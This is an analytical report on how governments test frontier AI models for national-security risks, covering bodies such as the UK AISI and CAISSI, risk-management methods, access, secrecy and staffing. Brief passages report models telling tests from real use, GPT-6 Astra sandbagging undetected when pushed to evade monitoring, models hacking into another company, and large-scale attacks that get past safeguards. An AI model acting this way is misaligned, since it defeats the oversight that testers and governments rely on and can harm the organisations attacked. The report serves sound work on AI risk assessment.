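# How governments can assess national-security risks from advancing AI: finding, forecasting and reducing them

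## What the assessment must decide, and the terms it uses

Governments now test some of the most capable AI models before the public can use them. A model that writes software can also help people break into computer networks. For several models released in 2025, developers could not rule out that a novice would get real help towards a biological weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Testing is one part of working out which harms a model could cause or enable, how likely and severe they are, how fast these risks are changing, and what to do about them. An assessment group is the government technical body that does this work, whatever its official name. The main ones are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026) and the US National Security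 Agency (NSA). The NSA has taken a key role in the American testing programme, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

A decision from the summer of 2026 illustrates what these groups are for. OpenAI had planned an open launch for its model GPT-5.6, but the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked it to start with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), called this the first such request to an American company before a launch. About 20 partners received the flagship version on 26 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). After CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI met with officials, the administration on 7 July cleared a broad launch for 9 July,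 as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026).

The case for giving defenders a head start is that the same skill also helps attackers. As the Brennan Center pointed out about an earlier model, Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds software flaws lets hospitals, banks and utilities patch them, but also lets attackers shut those institutions down. OpenAI complied but objected that a process like this keeps the best tools from the cyber defenders who need them, and that it should not become the default. The choice arose again in September, when OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited group of businesses so that they could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

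To choose well, an official would need to know whether the model can find and exploit flaws in the software that real hospitals and banks run, and how much skilled help it needs to do so. Tests can show both. The official would also need to know several things that no test of the model can show: who is likely to use it for attacks and whether they already have something nearly as good, how many flaws 20 partners can fix in two weeks, what happens to organisations that are not on the list, what the company's safeguards will stop, and how soon a competitor, perhaps a foreign one, will release an equally capable model.

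### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) at or near the highest capability of its time. The frontier moves, so the term is hard to write into a rule. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, set no fixed threshold of size or training compute, and note that the boundary also shifts with the tools and permissions a model gets. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead has the NSA's director designate "covered frontier models" on the basis of a classified benchmark of cyber capability. Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework built on that order was still unpublished in mid-October, so it was unclear which models it covers.

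A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as high voltage, a pathogen, or an AI model's ability to write working attack code.

Risk has two standard definitions. ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety standards, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an April 2026 review by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, takes its structure from ISO 31000 and its content from Guide 51, and national-security work can sensibly do the same. A risk is then a possible harm, described by how likely it is and how severe it would be. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs within a stated period (risk managers, unlike statisticians, use the word interchangeably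 with probability). Severity is the size of the harm if it occurs, measured in deaths, money, days without electricity or another suitable unit.

A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, against which target, and with what result. As Ziosi and colleagues note, threat modelling in cybersecurity means listing the threats to a computer system, whereas AI assessors often use the term for the threats that an AI system poses to others.

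Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards and other measures. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it, and its size depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. A baseline that moves with each release can hide a steady rise in risk. Suppose each of ten successive models adds 10 per cent to the risk left by its predecessor. Each increase looks modest, but after the tenth the risk is about 2.6 times its starting level.

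### Capability and risk: a worked example

Ziosi and colleagues sketch a moderately resourced criminal group that uses a model to collect email addresses, write malware and compose phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving access), and then holds small firms to ransom. Suppose that in a test the model writes a convincing phishing message 90 per cent of the time. That is a capability. The risk depends on how many attacks criminals attempt, how many succeed and what each success costs:

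expected yearly loss = attempts × share that succeed × loss per success

All the figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 1,000 | 2% | £200,000 | £4.0 million |
| Model, no safeguards | 1,500 | 3% | £200,000 | £9.0 million |
| Model with account checks and monitoring | 1,200 | 2.5% | £200,000 | £6.0 million |
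| Model, no safeguards, but firms keep offline backups | 1,500 | 3% | £40,000 | £1.8 million |

The test score is 90 per cent in every case, but the risk varies. Without safeguards, the marginal risk is £5 million a year. With them, the residual risk is £6 million, of which the model accounts for £2 million. Backups reduce the risk by more than the safeguards do, and they are independent of the model. If the criminals already have an equally good open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, losses are £9 million before the new model appears. The new model's marginal risk is then close to zero, even though the total is as high as in any row.

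The same gap appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which puts the model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level needs no step-by-step human help to find unknown flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and turn them into working attacks. The rating is alarming, but it describes only capability, not how many people will attempt attacks, whom they will target, or how much harm the victims will suffer. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to use test results in an estimate that includes these factors.

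A great advantage of capability as evidence is that assessors can measure it before release. If a model truly cannot do a step, it adds no risk through that step, so a well-run test that finds no ability can rule out that source of risk. If the test finds ability, assessors still have to determine whether that ability adds risk.

The formula can also give the same result for very different risks. An expected loss of £9 million might come from 45 ransomed firms, or from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £9 billion failure of the payment system. A government should not treat these alike, so the assessment needs to report likelihood and severity as separate numbers.

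### The risk-management cycle

ISO 31000 arranges the work in stages. In the version that Ziosi and colleagues use there are five: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

Planning sets the scope, the objectives and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The scope determines which risks the identification stage looks for, and the evaluation stage judges those risks against the criteria. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that Executive Order 14409 deals mainly with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. A group that kept strictly to that scope would have no reason to ask about pathogens. Older industries have exact criteria for acceptable risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear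 regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

Identification then produces a risk register: a list of hazards and other sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the controls already in place and the consequences, with the assumptions and methods behind each entry. Analysis takes the entries and estimates likelihood and severity, using model tests, incident reports, expert judgement and whatever else is to hand. It passes on a level of risk, ideally with its uncertainty. Evaluation compares that level with the criteria from planning and yields a decision to accept the risk or reduce it, with priorities. Mitigation changes something, for instance who gets the model or how closely the company monitors its use. The changed situation goes back to analysis, because somebody has to estimate the residual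 risk, and the loop continues until the risk is acceptable or the model stays unreleased. Recording, consultation and monitoring run alongside all five stages. (ISO 31000 itself calls the last stage treatment, and allows an organisation to transfer a risk or simply accept it. Ziosi and colleagues leave those options out since they do not make anybody safer.)

The cycle fails if planning and analysis use different units. Most frontier developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured capability at which an agreed action is due, so an estimate in deaths or pounds per year cannot be compared with them. The cycle also fails if its stages happen out of order. The June order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for covered models, but the request to OpenAI came about three weeks into that period. If officials had written acceptance criteria by then, they have not published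 them, so outsiders cannot tell which finding between 26 June and 7 July led to the change from a limited release to a broad one.

### Why a reactor or an aircraft is easier

An aircraft has a specific purpose, and its certifiers know roughly where it will fly, who will fly it and what counts as failure. The one-in-a-billion limit makes sense only in that context. A frontier model is general-purpose. Customers adapt it for tasks its developer never considered, connect it to other software and build products on top of it. In a hazard and operability study, engineers go through a design and ask of each part what happens if there is more, less or none of some quantity. Techniques like this rely on the system being bounded. Ziosi and colleagues report that the complexity of frontier systems makes these methods harder to apply, and that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

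AI capabilities are also advancing quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Seven months later OpenAI released the model that it rated Critical for cyber capability. An assessment can also become outdated without a new model, because later users may give the same model better tools, more attempts or more computing time than the testers did. Bengio and colleagues say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

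Another difficulty is that adversaries adapt, looking for ways round the safeguards they meet. In one public competition that Ziosi and colleagues cite, participants collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of models from seven companies. Likelihood therefore depends partly on the defence, and a rate measured before a safeguard is introduced may not hold afterwards. The model under test can pose a similar difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without detection.

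Finally, assessors have few or no AI catastrophes to count. If nobody has seen a given kind of AI disaster in four years of watching, and its rate is constant, they can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a year (three divided by the number of years). Showing by counting alone that the rate is below one in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 years without a disaster. Nuclear engineers face the same problem, so they break an accident into smaller failures, many of which have a track record. They combine these in fault trees, which work back from an accident to its causes, and event trees, which work forward from a first failure to its possible outcomes. Nobody has a comparable record for most steps of an AI-assisted attack. Public databases of AI incidents help only a little, since they depend largely on voluntary reports and favour incidents that drew publicity. Ziosi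 and colleagues say there are no relevant historical data on loss of control over a model.

### Three kinds of open problem

Ziosi and colleagues went through the five stages, listed 39 unresolved problems and sorted them by the obstacle to solving them. Some lack scientific or technical consensus. For example, researchers do not agree on how to keep capability tests valid as models improve. Others arise where practice conflicts with established risk management, as when a threshold on capability replaces a limit on harm. The rest, including the inconsistent baselines for marginal risk, are failures of implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do but do it unevenly or not at all.

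Sorting the problems this way helps an assessment group because different types need different remedies. More research will not fix companies' failure to follow a practice they already know about, and a legal duty to use a valid test does little good until such a test exists. Nearly half of the listed problems are conflicts with established risk management, about a third are failures of implementation, and only about a fifth stem from missing scientific consensus. These proportions are only a rough guide, since the list is illustrative and the review warns that an area may have few entries because nobody understands it well enough to identify its problems. Still, they suggest that a group should not attribute every problem to immature science.

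### Three classes of danger

A national-security assessment has to cover misuse by people, models that act outside their instructions, and advances by rival states. The first two correspond to what Bengio and colleagues call "malicious use" and "malfunctions". Their third category is systemic risk, such as effects on the labour market. A security assessment has a greater need for a category covering rivals, because another state may gain a capability that shifts the military or intelligence balance even if its models do exactly what their operators ask.

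Assessors need different evidence for each class, even where the hazard is the same. OpenAI, for example, strengthened Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions arising from either misuse or misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intends). The likelihood of misuse depends on who wants to attack, what access they have and whether safeguards hold. When a model acts outside its instructions, there may be no attacker, so the evidence has to come from how the model behaves in tests and in use.

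Assessors may never get to run a rival state's model. The American framework relies on companies that want the government's goodwill. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions as saying that "China doesn't care about that". If a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, assessors can download and test it, but criminals anywhere can download it too, which adds a danger of misuse to the danger from a rival state. If the developer keeps the weights private, assessors get no 30-day preview and have to infer what the model can do from intelligence, published results and whatever access the developer sells.

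## Setting up the group: mandate, access and independence

Before an assessment group starts testing, the government must decide whose questions the group answers, which risks it covers, how it gets access to models, who may see its results, what it publishes and who checks its work. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have made different choices, and the United States keeps changing its own.

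| Body | Main question | Hold on developers | Public output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI (US Commerce Department) | What can American and foreign models do, and how secure are they? | Voluntary agreements with five companies | Reports, until it stopped in 2026 |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | Is a model's cyber capability above a classified threshold? | Voluntary | None |
| AI Futures Steering Committee (Pentagon) | Where is AI heading, and what will adversaries do with it? | None | One report, due 31 January 2027 |
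| UK AISI | What can frontier models do, and do their safeguards hold? | Voluntary agreements | Trend reports, research papers, testing software |
| EU AI Office | Has the developer met its legal duties? | Legal powers, backed by fines | A list of models that pose systemic risk |

### Whose question the group answers

The American centre opened as the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The department re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

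NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's mandate. CAISSI is industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of American models and looks for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' models. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This last job can conflict with its evaluations, because finding an American model dangerous strengthens the case for the foreign rules that CAISSI is supposed to argue against.

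Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA has a much narrower question to answer. Its director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The decision determines which models the government asks to see early, but not what should happen to them after it has seen them.

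Neither job includes forecasting what models will be able to do in several years. Congress gave that task to the Pentagon in the annual defence authorisation act, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The act required the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyse where AI is heading over several time horizons, including any path to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work). It must also assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, and propose ways to defend against it. It meets at least once a quarter. The deputy secretary must send the congressional defence committees a report by 31 January 2027 and make the unclassified part public.

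The committee's members are senior enough to act on a forecast, since they control budgets and doctrine. But the law does not require them to give probabilities or to check later how their forecasts turned out. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027, eleven months after its report is due, so someone else will have to score any forecasts it makes about AI in 2030.

The UK AISI serves the British government as a whole. *Our 2025 year in review*, by its director, Beaumont (2025), describes exercises and briefings that helped national-security agencies and other departments plan for new capabilities and coordinate faster in a crisis. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act of 2024. That Act leaves national security to the member states, so the Office deals with risks to the general public, even where these involve the same weapons and models.

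### Which risks are in scope

CAISSI is to focus on "demonstrable risks", for which NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This limit keeps a small staff from spending its time on speculation, but it also delays work on any danger until somebody has shown it is real. Models acting outside their instructions now meet that standard, though NIST's examples still don't include loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar cases.

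In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to cover nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, as well as chemical, biological and cyber risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, who came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Such a taskforce is useful because testers at a standards agency cannot tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is correct, and the people who can are mostly in the Energy Department's laboratories.

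The June 2026 order is even narrower because its benchmark measures only cyber capability. The unpublished August 2026 framework may be broader. People briefed on it told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national-security risks", but does not clearly define either term.

The UK AISI has the widest technical scope of the testing bodies. According to Beaumont, it covers cyber, chemical and biological risks, tests models for early signs of self-replication and for sandbagging (a model hiding its abilities during a test), and has studied AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. This is partly because it has more money. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

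### Access to models

The US government's access to companies' models began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the U.S. AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). CAISI has since renegotiated these agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

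Under these agreements, developers often supply a version of the model with safeguards reduced or removed. A commercial model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who has only that version may not be able to tell whether the model lacks an ability or is refusing to use it. That matters because anyone who steals the model or gets around its refusals gets the underlying ability. A group should ask for the version the public will use as well, because residual risk depends on how well its safeguards hold.

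Executive Order 14409 provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners", such as the operators of critical infrastructure. Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before public release, but partners may have the model for some time before the public does, so the government could have it for more than a month before public release. An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

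At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. Results from a near-final model are more relevant, since even modest further training can change what a model does. But the developer then learns of any serious problem when it has a launch date and little time to change anything. A group with enough staff could test an early version to find problems and the final version to confirm that the developer has fixed them.

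Holding a model for review creates a security risk. During the review, the August framework limits employees' access, puts the model in high-security storage and requires detailed logs of who uses it. The Congressional Research Service warned that holding sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

The framework's most serious gap is that it leaves out open models. If testers find a danger in a closed model after launch, the company can restrict the model or switch it off. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a warning could prevent its spread only before release. CAISSI does examine open models after release, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. These assessments help defenders know what to expect, but they come too late to affect who gets the model.

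The order also rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer may decline to take part. According to DiMolfetta, the NSA wants access to "all" models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. A developer that refuses may still risk export controls. In June the government put them on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen security, according to Forlini. But export controls are a poor substitute for a right of access, because they can stop a company from supplying a model but do not give testers a copy of it.

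Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a software interface or to the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use these powers. It does not require the Office's approval for release, so a developer can launch a model before the Office evaluates it.

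British access, like American access, rests on agreements. Beaumont reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, and that the government has memoranda committing Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere to work with it. Joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request. This is good evidence that voluntary cooperation can produce findings a company would rather not have, but weaker evidence about what happens when a company does not want to cooperate. The institute also depends on the goodwill of the companies it assesses.

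### Who sees the results and who publishes them

Under the order, the government shares results from the NSA's classified benchmark with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework, which covers the rules for access, confidentiality and choosing partners, but the White House has kept it private. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the government need not broadcast a document just because it is unclassified.

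There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out that published offensive benchmarks could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems. Publication can also spoil a test, because a developer may train on the questions, deliberately or not, and raise the score without improving the ability the test is supposed to measure.

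Neither argument applies to the rest of the framework. Companies need to know how long a review lasts, how officials choose trusted partners and how to contest a decision, and an attacker would learn little from these details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered or who the partners were, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Nor could anyone outside the process say whether any allied government qualified as a partner, and Britain did not respond when Axios asked (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the approach "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret,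 voluntary rules".

CAISSI's silence is harder to explain on security grounds, because its mandate calls for unclassified evaluations. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The 2024 agreements never provided for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the centre broke no promise to publish. This is a reason to require publication in the mandate from the start, with a deadline and a short list of permitted omissions.

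Britain has shown that a government can publish a good deal. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave figures from two years of testing in cyber, biology, chemistry and software engineering, and governments, companies and academics use the institute's free testing software. Developers have kept giving the institute models. This suggests that governments should publish their criteria, general method and summary results with their uncertainty, but restrict the test questions and the transcripts of successful attacks. It does not prove that publishing a detailed test of hacking ability would be safe, since trends across many models reveal far less.

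### Who checks the group

Secrecy matters more if the same people write and apply the standard. Under the order, the NSA helps build the benchmark, and its director decides which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch errors. The director must consult other officials, but they belong to the same administration, and several helped design the process. A benchmark that is too easy would delay harmless models because they would meet the threshold, while one that misses a new method of attack would let a dangerous model through without review.

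The federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are independently run organisations that do long-term research for a government sponsor. The federation's four candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a model is covered. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

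The federation accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The delay could be a bigger problem than the expense. If the outside check took ten days for each model (an invented figure), it would use a third of a 30-day review. Officials could avoid most of the delay by having the centre examine the benchmark before a model arrives, then audit a sample of decisions.

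Another weakness of the proposal is that the centres, though independent of AI companies, are much less independent of the Pentagon, which pays them and to which the NSA belongs. The federation counts their existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage. Those relationships do help the centres work quickly, but they also make it harder to catch a mistake that the NSA would prefer not to admit. A sponsor outside the Defense Department, or a duty to send findings to Congress as well as to the NSA, would help.

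CAISSI raises the opposite problem, because critics fear political interference. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics worry that staff might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. The centre is poorly placed to resist such pressure because its leadership has been unstable. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then.

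Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because test results are useful only if decision-makers consult them, and the White House made the decisions on GPT-5.6. But the risk comes largely from how informal the arrangement is. If a director reports by unwritten request, outsiders cannot see what the centre found or what happened to the finding as it was passed up to the White House.

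A government can give its assessment group both influence and independence by writing the reporting line into law. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal for an enlarged CAISSI, would by statute make the director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and require the director to report to Congress every year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies would examine its scientific rigour. Nobody has tested this design on an AI assessor. Three years is a long time in this field, so an annual outside review of a few assessments would be more suitable.

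### The staff it needs

The same proposal gives the most detailed public estimate of what a capable American group would need. It recommends 80 to 150 technical staff in all. Of the group's staff, 40 to 60 per cent would work in technical research, including evaluations, and 25 to 35 per cent in security operations, including attacking safeguards and working out how somebody could weaponise a model. Another 10 to 15 per cent would work on policy and strategy, and 15 to 20 per cent in support functions such as law, procurement and computing.

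The proposal estimates running costs at $67 million to $155 million a year, after $155 million to $275 million to set up. CAISSI's $10 million is about 15 per cent of the lower running-cost estimate, while the UK AISI's budget, roughly eight times CAISSI's, falls within the running-cost range. Much of the set-up cost comes from security, because some tests need the model's full set of trained parameters, which a hostile state would want to steal. For computing, 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The proposal concludes that without a sufficiently secure site, the group could not safely host the most sensitive models and would have to do without some tests. Executive Order 14409 provides no new money for this and relies on existing appropriations.

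Money alone would not fill the posts quickly. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, found that the federal government has some capable AI security teams, but they are often small and overstretched, and lack the mix of disciplines needed for a crisis that spans several fields. Most of the expertise is in companies, universities, non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres. The government typically takes months to hire someone, and security clearance adds to the delay. In 2026, only eleven days passed between the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the decision to allow a broad one, so a group that starts recruiting when a worrying model arrives will finish long after the decision on its release.

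O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend preparing staff in advance. Agencies would first list the AI security experts they already employ. A National AI Reserve Corps would keep outside experts with clearances ready for a crisis, and the government would sign contracts beforehand that it could activate immediately. They also call for wider hiring powers, faster security clearances and better technical recruiters. TRAINS already does some of this by lending specialists from other agencies to CAISI, but it cannot supply skills that no agency has.

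A reserve would again raise the problem of independence, because many of the people who know a frontier model best have worked for its developer or a competitor, and may own shares in one of them. Conflict-of-interest rules slow their appointment for good reason. If members declared their employers and shareholdings on joining, and updated these declarations every year, the group would know in a crisis whom it could assign to each company's model.

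## Finding the risks

Once a group has staff and access to models, it has to decide which harms to look for. No list of harms can be complete, because a frontier model has no fixed purpose and some of the worst outcomes may have no precedent, but a group can still search methodically. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic way of finding hazards.

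### Taxonomies and registers

A taxonomy is a ready-made classification of risks. The group goes through the categories with specialists and records in the risk register what each could mean for its own country. This is quick, and it stops people from listing only the dangers they work on.

Qiao and colleagues show that existing taxonomies sort risks by different principles. The EU's AI Act classifies applications by level of risk, while company frameworks go by what a model can do. Qiao and colleagues sort risks by effect, with separate areas for crime, false information, critical systems, slow social change and catastrophe. Each taxonomy leaves gaps. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas, from cyber attacks to self-replication, but omits nuclear and radiological weapons, both of which the American TRAINS taskforce covers. Qiao and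 colleagues leave out military uses. Going through two taxonomies built on different principles is therefore an easy way to find omissions.

The typical mistake in listing risks is to believe the list is complete. A taxonomy takes a long time to build and, as Ziosi and colleagues note, can look complete when there is little data behind it. Keeping every old version of the list helps because it lets assessors see how fast the list is growing, and one that gained ten entries last month is probably still missing some.

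### Threat models

Threat modelling turns a category of risk into a sequence of events that an analyst can check. The analyst chooses an actor, notes what that actor can already do, lists the steps towards a target, marks those where an AI model would help, and states the consequence. If a criminal gang is already good at every step of a ransom attack except writing malware, the ability to test for in the model is writing malware. The analyst can also work backwards, for example from a two-day failure of card payments to the events that could cause it.

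Threat modelling works best where others have already mapped the steps that lead to harm. For cyber attacks, analysts can use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Nothing comparable exists for loss of control, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026). A group that relies on threat models will therefore tend to fill its risk register with familiar crimes. It may also overlook harm that nobody intends, because threat modelling usually starts with someone who wants to do damage.

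Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI instead start by asking where the model will run (the deployment environment), who or what could cause harm (the threat source), and which ability would make that harm possible (the enabling capability). Analysts combine the answers into concrete scenarios and work out which could lead to an outcome they have declared unacceptable. A model's skill at finding software flaws, for example, produces different scenarios on a criminal's rented server, in a bank's security team and in a power company's control room. Considering the setting is useful because Ziosi and colleagues found that many company frameworks concentrate on capabilities and pay less attention to how and where people will use a model.

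The drawback is the large number of combinations. A hypothetical list of six environments, five sources and eight capabilities gives 240, and analysts who skim them may miss the one that matters. The scheme is also poorly suited to harms that arise from several models acting together. Shanghai AI Lab tested whether groups of AI agents would collude in fraud, but gave collusion no risk rating because a single model's capability does not determine it.

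### Hazards without a broken part

Traditional engineering methods mostly look for parts that fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and defence, looks for failures of control, including those that occur when every part works. It has four stages:

1. List the losses that would be unacceptable, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to them under the worst conditions.
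2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives orders to what, and what information comes back.
3. Take each order, or control action, and find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could bring those circumstances about.

At the third stage, the analyst considers four ways an action can be unsafe. Suppose a government has given hospitals early access to a model, and officials can suspend a hospital's access if somebody steals its login. It would be unsafe to leave access in place after a theft, to suspend it while the hospital is using the model to fix a serious flaw, to suspend it too late, or to restore it before the hospital has changed its passwords.

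Suppose a monitor reports suspicious use at the end of each day, officials respond within minutes, and an attack takes three hours. The monitor and the officials both do their jobs, but the attack still succeeds. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every component operates properly. A fault tree could easily miss this kind of loss because no component failed.

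The evidence that STPA finds real problems is encouraging but limited. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably not have led to at least four major incidents if they had been discovered earlier. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary developer that uses an AI coding agent internally. They reconstructed its controls from real companies' published frameworks and from regulation. These sources specified who could widen a model's deployment, but not who could narrow it or who was responsible for reporting incidents. Companies may have assigned these roles without saying so publicly. Even so, a government group could do this kind of analysis before it has access to any model, then ask the companies to provide the missing information.

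STPA does not show how likely a hazard is, and its results depend on who draws the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different hazard lists from the same sources. A group can use these differences to estimate how many hazards it has missed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two teams work separately, and one finds 40 hazards and the other 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is about 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things.

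### Red teaming, scanning and incident reports

In open-ended red teaming, skilled testers probe a model without a fixed script. They need access to the model, realistic tools and enough time to investigate anything odd. Each finding goes into the register, and many become standard tests. Red teaming can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to describe. For example, joint work between the UK AISI and two developers uncovered new ways to defeat a model's refusals.

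But the testers' imagination limits what tests can find. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers choose the prompts, the environment and the hazards to look for, and that a model may conceal what it can do. The paper discusses a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Such a result provides little evidence about plans the teams did not think of, and none about later models.

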